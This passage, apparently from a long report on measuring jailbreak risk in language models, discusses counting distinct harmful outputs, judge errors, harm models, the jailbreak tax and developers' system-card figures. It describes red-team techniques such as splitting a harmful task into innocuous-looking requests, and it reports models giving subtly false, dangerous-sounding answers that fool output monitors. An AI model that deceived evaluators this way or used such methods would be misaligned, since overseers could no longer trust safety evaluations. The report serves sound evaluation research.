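Chiu and Chao offer a way to correct the estimated number of classes. They replace the observed number of classes seen once with an estimate based on the numbers seen two, three and four times, which errors should affect less. In a sample of viruses from pig faeces, this reduced the number seen once from 8,025 to 2,831 and the Chao1 estimate from 62,057 to 10,261. The method needs a lot of data. It can't be used on the phishing example, because no class there was seen exactly four times and the formula would divide by zero. It also wouldn't remove a mistake that a judge makes repeatedly.

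### Asking more than once, or asking several judges

A judge that is itself a language model can give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, found that requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered attack success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The difference disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0. They conclude that single verdicts inflate these rates, but the stricter rule also rejects real successes. If a judge recognizes a harmful response 90% of the time, it will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the verdicts repeatable without extra computation, although the judge may then repeat the same mistake.

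*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges share weaknesses, so using several helps less than it would if their errors were independent. On some requests, its four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong, and each judge was much less accurate on responses that the others had misjudged. If errors were independent, two judges that each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless responses would both flag only one in a million.

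The study also found that average judge accuracy rose to 70% when it kept only the 41 of its 100 requests that judges graded most accurately. Part of that gain may be luck, because the same labels were used to choose the requests and to measure accuracy on them. A count of distinct outputs that dropped the other 59 requests would also miss every kind of harmful answer that only those requests draw out.

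## When does another distinct harmful output add risk?

Even with a perfect judge, a higher count of distinct harmful outputs does not necessarily mean more danger. Suppose an attacker wants one piece of technical knowledge, such as how to exploit a particular software flaw, and a model explains it correctly. Further correct explanations would hardly help, because the attacker needed only one. On this view, the risk depends on whether the attacker can get a working answer at all, which the ASR already measures.

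### Two harm functions

Whether the objection succeeds depends on how harm grows with the number of outputs. Let k be the number of distinct harmful outputs that an attacker can get from a model for one request, and s the harm that any one of them can do. The objection assumes that harm saturates, or stops growing, after the first useful output:

saturating harm = s if k ≥ 1, and 0 if k = 0

The simplest argument for counting assumes that every output adds the same amount:

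additive harm = s · k

A model with 20 distinct harmful outputs is as dangerous as a model with one under the saturating function, and 20 times as dangerous under the additive function. Many real harms probably fall somewhere in between. A fraudster's second kind of phishing email may fool people who ignored the first, but the twentieth will probably fool few people who saw through the other nineteen.

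### Why testers look for universal jailbreaks

Neither function describes a harmful project with many steps, where the attacker needs answers to many different questions and twenty answers to one question don't help with the rest. For this reason, some developers and safety institutes look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on most requests in a field.

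Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks when it defends against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They argue that a model gives a non-expert significant help only if it helps with the vast majority of the questions that come up and its answers are detailed, specific and reliably accurate. The answers must be reliable because the non-expert can't check them. If a task depends on ten answers, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, all ten will be right only 35% of the time.

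To test an early version of their safeguards, Sharma and colleagues offered outside testers up to $15,000 for a method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours of trying, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail of an unguarded model, and nobody got more than six with a similar level of detail. Six out of ten would be a high ASR, 60%, but it wouldn't be enough for a non-expert who needed all ten. But an expert who lacked only one of the answers might need nothing more, and in that case the single-success objection applies again.

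The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reasons similarly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a 2025 talk about the institute's work, Davies contrasts a one-off toxic reply with a method that consistently produces harmful, accurate information. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, so a pass-or-fail result would not distinguish between systems. The institute therefore also compares how much effort a jailbreak takes. Davies reports that the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours between some models over six months.

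A search for universal jailbreaks measures how many harmful requests a single attack can get the model to answer. For a project with many steps, that number matters much more than how many different harmful answers the model gives to each request, which the search doesn't measure.

### When variety does harm

Fraud is the clearest case in which different answers to one request could add harm. A spam filter that detects one phishing email can block every copy of it. Suppose a filter has an 80% chance of blocking each kind of email, independently of the others. A fraudster with one kind has a 20% chance of getting anything through, and a fraudster with 20 kinds has a 99% chance. The real gain is probably smaller, because filters detect features that many kinds share, such as a suspicious link.

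Different emails also suit different victims. A fake delivery notice works best on someone who is expecting a parcel. But a fraudster who sends each person a single email benefits from having several kinds only if they can guess which kind suits whom. The same goes for disinformation, where a false story that persuades one group may put off another.

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is developing with other companies. One of its four criteria is breadth, the number of distinct targets, tasks or attack types for which a technique works. Anthropic argues that an attacker with a broad technique can hit many targets or repeat an attack at scale, and so do "far more damage" than with one that works only once. This supports an additive view of harm, but it is a developer's judgement, not a measurement. Breadth also refers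 to the range of tasks that one technique opens up, rather than the range of answers to one request.

Ma and colleagues found that the financial scams in their collection resembled real types of fraud, which suggests that fraudsters could use some of that variety. They did not test whether 20 kinds of scam would defraud more people than one, and neither did any other experiment described so far. Additional kinds of scam plausibly add harm, but the case for this still rests mostly on reasoning.

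An attacker may also be able to produce variations without the model under test. Someone with one convincing phishing email can ask a model without safeguards to rewrite it for other senders and victims. A count of distinct outputs then overstates the extra harm, unless the attacker could not easily have made the others from the first.

### How much remains after a fix

If harm saturates, a model with 20 kinds of harmful output is no more dangerous than a model with one. A developer can still use the count to estimate how likely a fix is to leave some harmful output unblocked. Suppose the fix blocks each kind with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one kind survives is 10% for the model with one kind and 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, for the model with 20.

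Whether another distinct harmful output adds risk depends on how the fix works. A filter trained on fake bank alerts may miss fake delivery notices, so the number of kinds matters. But training the model to refuse all phishing requests could stop every kind at once.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic expects people to find other jailbreaks. Similarly, Samvelyan and colleagues' retrained model resisted nearly all the old attacks, but a new search still found attacks that worked. Both cases concern attack routes that remain after a fix, so neither is direct evidence about kinds of output. Hajra and colleagues' training experiment used varied outputs but did not separate the effect of variety from the effect of having more examples.

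### Weighting the outputs

Both harm functions treat every output as equally severe, certain to work and certain to reach an attacker. To relax this, let sᵢ be the harm that output i can do, uᵢ the probability that it works when someone uses it, and rᵢ the probability that an attacker gets it within a given number of attempts. The additive function becomes

weighted additive harm = Σᵢ sᵢ · uᵢ · rᵢ

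For the saturating function, suppose that all the outputs enable the same harm s, that they succeed or fail independently, and that the attacker can try each one in turn. The expected harm is then

weighted saturating harm = s · [1 − Πᵢ (1 − uᵢ · rᵢ)]

The table compares three invented models, with s and every sᵢ set to 1.

| Distinct outputs | Chance that each one works (u) | Chance of getting each one (r) | Saturating harm | Additive harm |
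|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 8.00 |

The model with 20 rare and mostly useless outputs is less dangerous than the model with one good output, whichever function we use. Even under the saturating function, 20 good outputs are more dangerous than one, because the attacker can try another if the first fails or never appears. So the single-success objection is fully correct only when the first output is almost certain to be available and to work.

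Backups help only an attacker who can tell which outputs work. A fraudster can tell from the replies. A non-expert with 20 conflicting sets of technical instructions, only one of them correct, may have to pick at random, with a 5% chance of being right. More variety then makes the model less useful to the attacker. Anthropic's draft scale therefore gives a lower score to a technique that produces many outputs if only a few of them work and it takes an expert to tell which.

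A few severe outputs can also outweigh many milder ones. Each step up Anthropic's scale is supposed to be several times as serious as the last. If "several" means five, one output does as much harm as 25 outputs two steps below it. Anthropic also allows a single output to raise a jailbreak's rating even when the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable, for example if the output reveals a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

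Some responses counted as successes do almost no harm. *Depth, Not Breadth* graded the severity of responses that its judge had already accepted, and put those that only restated the task in the lowest class. Besides its headline count, it separately reports the responses that someone could act on. It also compared models with and without a particular defence. On the three models with enough data, the share of successes that someone could act on differed by at most 3.5 percentage points, so the successes that got past the defence were about as serious as those obtained without it.

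### The jailbreak tax

Usefulness is the hardest weight to measure. It takes an expert to tell whether dangerous instructions would work, and even an expert can't easily tell whether the model would have done better without the jailbreak. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by using questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse ordinary maths or biology questions, used eight jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and marked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to mention things like bombs, so that its existing safety training would make it refuse.

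They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

Accuracy when jailbroken includes only questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. A tax of zero means the jailbroken model is as accurate as usual, and a tax of 100% means it gets everything wrong.

The jailbreak tax, the share of a model's normal accuracy lost under a jailbreak, varied widely. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of school maths problems. Under an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request, the tax was 91%, so the model got only about 8% right. Some of that loss may have occurred because the rewriting changed the problem itself. The highest tax in any test was 92%, but some other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks drew answers more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26%. Nikolić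 and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy, so a tester can't infer how useful the answers are from the attack success rate.

A high tax could also inflate a count of distinct outputs. A maths problem has one correct answer and any number of wrong ones, so a model that makes more mistakes can produce more different answers. At 8% accuracy, about 18 of 20 answers would be wrong on average, and those could all be different. The same may be true of harmful instructions, because there are usually more ways to get them wrong than right.

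### Do newer models lose as much?

Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was about as high for the largest Llama 3.1 model as for the smaller ones. Anthropic's results on newer models differ. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models under 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless biology questions. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7% on average and only 2% under the strongest jailbreak in the study.

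Part of the contrast with the earlier study may arise because Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the questions under each jailbreak and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. But they did this for every model, so it doesn't explain why the more capable models lost less. Their explanation is that many of the jailbreaks disguise the request, and a more capable model is better at understanding the disguised text.

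Accuracy fell more on tasks that needed more reasoning. The average drop across all the models was 21.8% on the set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual training to refuse lost 40%.

The multiple-choice format may hide some of the damage. With four options, a model that normally scores 80% would still score about 25% by guessing, so a total loss of knowledge would look like a 69% loss. The study also covers only one developer's models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Still, the study is good evidence that developers can't rely on jailbreaks to make strong models much less capable, and Zhu and colleagues advise against doing so in a safety case. More of the distinct outputs counted for a strong model may therefore be usable.

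### False and invented instructions

A model's answer to a harmful request can also be useless because the model made it up. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) found that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations of this kind.

In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) built software that divides an answer into steps, searches the web for evidence on each step, checks that the order makes sense, and scores how well someone could follow the steps. They ran it on multi-step answers from four datasets, all already labeled as successful jailbreaks.

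| Dataset | Answers checked | Answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 26 (51%) |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 17 (35%) |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 15 (22%) |
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 0 |

These are disagreements with the original labels, and nobody established independently which side was right. The software certainly makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues gave it 154 answers from models that had chosen to mislead the user instead of refusing, and it accepted 42% of them as successful jailbreaks. Five other judging methods did worse, accepting between 57% and 96%. (The researchers didn't confirm that every one of these answers was wrong.)

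Deliberately false answers may become a bigger problem as models improve. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are subtly wrong. These answers fooled every output monitor tested, and more capable models were better at writing them. Zhu and colleagues' experiment would probably miss this behaviour, because their questions were harmless and gave the model no reason to mislead. A strong model might therefore keep nearly all its accuracy on harmless questions and still give useless answers to harmful ones.

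Weighting outputs by usefulness is wrong for some requests. Wu and colleagues point out, for example, that a model should refuse to write threats against an identifiable person whether or not the content is accurate. The harm from a threat doesn't depend on working instructions.

### What an attacker could get elsewhere

An output adds less risk if the attacker could have got the same help without the model. Anthropic's draft scale therefore begins with capability gain, or how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. If the gain is zero, the scoring stops, however broad the technique is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have been dangerous, but finding it today adds nothing because every security scanner already detects it.

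This argument was central to a dispute in June 2026, when the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning of a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argues that a single narrow jailbreak should not force a company to withdraw a model. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, and its statement says the directive gave no specific details of the government's concern, so this account covers only one side of the dispute.

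When models are compared with each other, ten companies whose models all give the same harmful answer can each say that the answer is available elsewhere, even though their models together make it available. Comparing a model with tools that don't depend on safeguarded models avoids this problem.

A model's explanation can be more useful than the same information on the internet. The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for people who used leading models as for people who had only the internet. For example, if 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 34% of the group with models would have. So a tester shouldn't drop an output from the count just because its facts are public.

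Availability elsewhere also changes quickly. According to the institute's report, openly available models are four to eight months behind the leading closed ones, so a kind of output that only one model can produce today may be available from an open model within a year.

### More capable or just more talkative?

Ma and colleagues found a correlation between user ratings and variety, which suggests that a high count may reflect a model's general ability. To distinguish general ability from weak safeguards, a tester could compare a model's responses to harmful requests with its responses to similar harmless ones. Suppose two models each produce 20 kinds of phishing email, but the first produces 22 kinds of ordinary marketing email and the second produces 80. Safety training has probably narrowed the second model's harmful range much more.

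That comparison helps a developer judge the training, but it doesn't make the second model's 20 kinds of phishing email less dangerous. If the second model is also more capable, each email may be more convincing.

Longer responses can inflate a count without adding danger. Suppose a model knows ten scams and lists five of them in every response. There are 252 ways to choose five scams from ten, so a tester who treats each new list as a new kind of output could count up to 252 kinds. Counting individual scams instead of whole responses would give ten. The tester would still have to decide whether to compare models at equal numbers of responses or equal amounts of text. If the attacker has a limited number of attempts, comparing at equal numbers of responses makes more sense, because a model that lists five scams at a time gives that attacker more scams per attempt.

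## What do developers and safety institutes report, and what would a fuller report contain?

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model sold with two levels of safeguards. It uses several of the measures discussed so far.

| Test | What Anthropic reports | Result |
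|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in seven languages | Share of single responses that were harmless | 94.67% |
| Malicious requests to a coding agent | Share refused, with ten responses to each of 61 requests | 90.3% |
| Fixed set of prompt injections | Chance of a success within 1, 10 or 15 attempts | 0.1%, 0.7%, 1.0% |
| Prompt injections from a trained attacker | Share of attempts that succeeded, and scenarios with a success in 200 attempts | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios |
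| Outside experts seeking software exploits | Hours spent and universal jailbreaks found | 74 hours, none found |

The first figure is for the model without a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives in a product. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat site, the harmless share rose to 99.53%. Harmful responses were about eleven times as common without the prompt, so a rate means little unless the reader knows which configuration the developer tested.

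Anthropic says it grades these responses strictly so that it can see "a larger variety of potential failure modes". It describes one, in which the model refuses the explicit request but then gives related practical detail. But it reports the result as a single percentage covering all kinds of failure.

The coding-agent figure is a per-attempt rate. The model refused about 551 of 610 attempts, which leaves about 59 that it did not refuse. Those could come from six requests that it nearly always carried out, or from 59 requests that it carried out once each, so the share of requests with at least one failure in ten attempts could be anywhere from 10% to 97%.

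Anthropic reports both per-scenario and per-attempt rates for the trained attacker. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, failed in 27 of the 40 scenarios with its reasoning turned on, compared with 31 for Fable 5.1. But only 2.68% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 9.26% on Fable 5.1. In 8,000 attempts, that is about 214 successes compared with 741. When Anthropic added software that looks for injected instructions, Fable 5.1's per-attempt rate fell by 78%, to 2.05%, but the number of broken scenarios fell by only 42%, to 18.

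All three figures for the fixed set of injections rest on five successes in 7,124 runs, a rate of 0.07%. The published figures for ten and fifteen attempts, 0.7% and 1.0%, match what the formula for independent attempts gives from that rate, so they add almost nothing to it. With only five successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.16%. Even at the top of that range, the model would be far better than the other developers' models in the comparison, the best of which failed 9.2% of the time within fifteen attempts.

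The number of jailbreaks found in the expert test depends on the counting rule. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 candidate breaks in four tasks. Anthropic judged one to be permitted use. In the other ten, the testers had split a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit, and in the remaining four a less capable model supplied the crucial steps. A reader could fairly count 11 breaks, ten, or four, or none if Fable 5.1 had to produce the exploit alone. Since all ten used the same general approach, they might also count as a single attack route.

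Anthropic also reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports the same for that model. This finding covers only the worst case, so it would hold for a model with ten jailbreaks one step below critical as well as for a model with none.

### Other developers and testers

OpenAI's main measure for GPT-5.6 is the share of responses that don't break its content policies. Its older tests had become too easy to show much progress, so it now uses conversations that resemble difficult cases from real use, chosen because its existing models handled them poorly. OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so multiplying them by the number of daily messages wouldn't give a valid estimate of how many harmful responses users receive.

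OpenAI reports that its later model GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to such conversations and to attacks written by people. A revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. That statement was about alignment tests, but it also applies to jailbreak tests, where estimating the number of unseen kinds of harmful output is one way to quantify what the tests may have missed.

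Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives automated safety results as changes from an earlier model. These show whether the model improved, but an improvement of one percentage point could mean a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which halves them, or from 41% to 40%, which barely reduces them.

The UK AI Security Institute measures effort by reporting how long its experts need to find a jailbreak, which rose from ten minutes to seven hours in the example mentioned earlier. It also worked with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the security company Gray Swan on the fixed set of prompt injections in Anthropic's table. That benchmark contains 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose from public competitions after removing duplicates, but the headline result is the chance that an attack succeeds within a given number of attempts. MLCommons, an industry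 and academic consortium, reports the share of individual responses that its judge flags.

One outside study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), comes closer to covering several routes. It used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and checked every apparent success with a second round of judging. The low failure rates given earlier for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from this study.

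None of the measures above counts distinct harmful outputs, but most of the data needed for such a count already exists. Anthropic's trained attacker made 200 attempts in each scenario, and Anthropic's coding-agent test generated ten responses to each request. Some of the additional work would be saving and sorting responses that developers already generate.

### A fuller report, step by step

A developer who wanted to report variety as well as frequency could proceed as follows.

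1. Before testing, write down the requests, attack routes, number of attempts, judge and rule for when two responses are the same. Choose the rule to suit the purpose of the report. Record the model's settings and safeguards too, and check them. Gray Swan found that some runs labelled "without thinking" in Anthropic's earlier cards had in fact used thinking, because a default setting had changed.
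2. Make the same number of attempts at every request with every route. Continue after a success and save every response. To measure the effect of a fix, test the old and new versions with the same procedure. Anthropic's figures for older models change from card to card because it updates its tests, so a "before" figure copied from an old card may not be comparable.
3. Have the judge grade every response. Then have people read the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest, and rate the severity of those that are really harmful.
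4. Mix the harmful responses from both versions, hide which version wrote each one, and sort them into kinds. Sorting them together ensures that both versions face the same rule, and hiding the source keeps the sorters from favouring the fix.
5. Publish the ASR for several budgets, the query risks, union coverage, the number of distinct harmful outputs at equal sample size, an estimate of unseen kinds, and severity. Publish the number of attempts and the judge's measured error rates alongside them.

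### An example before and after a fix

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 requests. For each request, the developer makes 200 attempts with each of five attack routes, or 1,000 attempts in total. It then trains the model to refuse more reliably and repeats the test.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every request the model fails on gives the same results. Before the fix, each such request produces 20 harmful responses of eight kinds, with 6, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 responses in each kind. After the fix, each produces 18 harmful responses in four of those kinds, with 11, 4, 2 and 1.

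| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| ASR with 1 attempt | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| ASR with 100 attempts | 52.9% | 50.3% |
| ASR with 1,000 attempts (union coverage of the five routes) | 60% | 59% |
| ASR of the best single route, 200 attempts | 41% | 40% |
| Average query risk on each failed request | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Distinct harmful outputs per failed request | 8 | 4 |
| Distinct harmful outputs in 18 harmful responses | 7.7 | 4 |
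| Good–Turing chance that the next harmful response is a new kind | 15% | 6% |
| Chao1 estimate of the total number of kinds | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Kinds that reviewers rated severe | 3 | 1 |

The figures for 1 and 100 attempts apply to an attacker who picks attempts at random from all five routes. Union coverage equals the ASR with 1,000 attempts because every attempt belongs to one of the routes.

The table shows that the range of harmful answers halved after the fix. The ASR alone would suggest that the fix did almost nothing, because it protected only one request out of 100. The slightly smaller number of harmful responses can't explain the narrower range, since 18 harmful responses drawn from the old version would contain 7.7 kinds on average. Chance is also a poor explanation, because the same fall appears across 59 requests.

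A reader should be more cautious about crediting the fix with the disappearance of any particular kind. If the model hasn't changed, a kind that appeared once in 1,000 attempts before the fix has a 37% chance of not appearing in another 1,000. For the kind with six responses, that would happen only about one time in 400.

The table is not evidence that the model is safe from an attacker who needs only one good answer. If the surviving severe kind is the most common one, which appeared in 11 of 1,000 attempts, the attacker has about a two-thirds chance of getting it within 100 attempts. The value of the fix also depends on the severity of the kinds it removed. If all three severe kinds had survived and only mild ones had disappeared, the count would have fallen by just as much, but the fix would have had little benefit.

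Training may simply have made the model more repetitive, which would also explain why it fails almost as often as before but with fewer kinds of answer. In that case, the missing kinds might return as soon as somebody asked for them. Testers can check this by requesting each missing kind directly, much as Ma and colleagues gave DeepSeek the 100 topics that it hadn't produced by itself. They can also check whether the model's answers to harmless requests have become more repetitive. If the new version refuses the direct requests and its answers to harmless ones are as varied as before, the fix probably did remove the missing kinds.

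The estimate of 4.5 kinds after the fix is a lower bound, like any Chao1 estimate, and it covers only the routes tested. So the developer should also run a fresh search for attacks on the new version, as Samvelyan and colleagues did.

### Time, money and access

The test in the example requires 100,000 responses from each version of the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, an outside tester would pay about $2,100 per version if requests averaged 100 tokens and responses averaged 500. If the model also wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each response, billed as output, the cost would be about $22,000 per version. Testing at 10,000 attempts per request would multiply either figure by ten.

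Reading the responses may be the tighter limit. The two versions together produce 2,262 harmful responses. At two minutes each, reading them would take 75 hours, about as long as Trajectory Labs spent on its whole test of Fable 5.1. That estimate excludes the time needed to read the judge's false positives and the sample of unflagged responses, and to sort the results. It also assumes that a reader can judge severity in two minutes, which is realistic for a phishing email but not for technical instructions that only a specialist can assess.

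With a fixed budget, the tester must choose between more requests and more attempts at each. If the tester spread the same 100,000 attempts over 1,000 requests, each request would produce two harmful responses on average at a query risk of 2%, too few to show much variety. With only ten requests, each would produce about 200, enough for a good count, but ten requests can't represent everything that users might ask. A reasonable compromise is to measure the ASR on a large set of requests and count distinct outputs on a smaller sample of those that drew harmful responses. That sample should be random, because the requests that draw harmful responses most often may not be the ones with the most varied answers.

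Developers can switch off individual safeguards to see which one stopped an attack, and they can use the estimation methods described earlier that require access to a model's internal workings. Outside testers often can't do either because they see only the finished product. Anthropic now requires external tests to run with its blocking classifiers on, which makes the results more realistic but harder to interpret. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model may answer instead. In the fixed prompt-injection test, the older model, Opus 4.8, took over in 23% of all runs and in about half of the coding runs. A tester who didn't record which model answered could count the two models' harmful outputs together.

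### Publishing the results

A report on distinct harmful outputs could help attackers if it included the outputs. Even short descriptions carry some risk, because attackers could use a list of the kinds that a model still produces after a fix to decide where to look. Publishing a working jailbreak technique is worse, because it makes the technique easier to obtain. Anthropic's proposed draft severity scale gives techniques that are already public the highest score for ease of access, so disclosing one would raise the jailbreak's severity on that scale.

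Much of the report can be public without this risk. Anyone can recalculate the fixed model's distinct count, Good–Turing estimate and Chao1 estimate from its class sizes (11, 4, 2 and 1), which reveal nothing about the content. A developer could publish the class sizes for every request, with each request identified by broad category, along with the sorting rule and a harmless example of how it works.

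Outsiders couldn't tell from the group sizes whether the developer had sorted the responses properly, so somebody independent would have to read the text. A safety institute or a contracted auditor could re-sort a random sample and publish how often its decisions matched the developer's. The most sensitive categories, such as biological weapons, might need tighter limits, with only the severity ratings and a few totals made public.

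### Gaming the count

If developers competed on the number of distinct harmful outputs, they could lower it without making their models safer. The easiest way is to choose a broader rule for which outputs count as the same after seeing the data. In the example, a rule that merged all phishing emails would reduce eight kinds to one. A developer could also exaggerate the effect of a fix by choosing, from several rules, the one under which the count falls most. Setting the rule in advance prevents both, but only if the developer has recorded it where others can check it.

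Less obvious choices have similar effects. A low temperature makes responses more alike, a short length limit cuts them off before they diverge, and a judge that misses unusual styles leaves whole kinds of output uncounted. Any of these could be an honest choice, so a reader needs to see the settings and know that they were the same in the before and after measurements.

A developer could also train the model to give one standard harmful answer. Such a model would have a distinct count of 1 however often it failed, but if that answer were a convincing phishing email, a fraudster could still use it. The problem would show in the query risk, which would stay high.

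Training on the test requests is harder to detect. A developer who knows the 100 requests can train the model to refuse them without making it refuse similar ones, which would improve every row of the table. Testers can guard against this by keeping some requests secret and replacing them regularly, but they would then have to retest older models on the new requests to keep the comparison fair.
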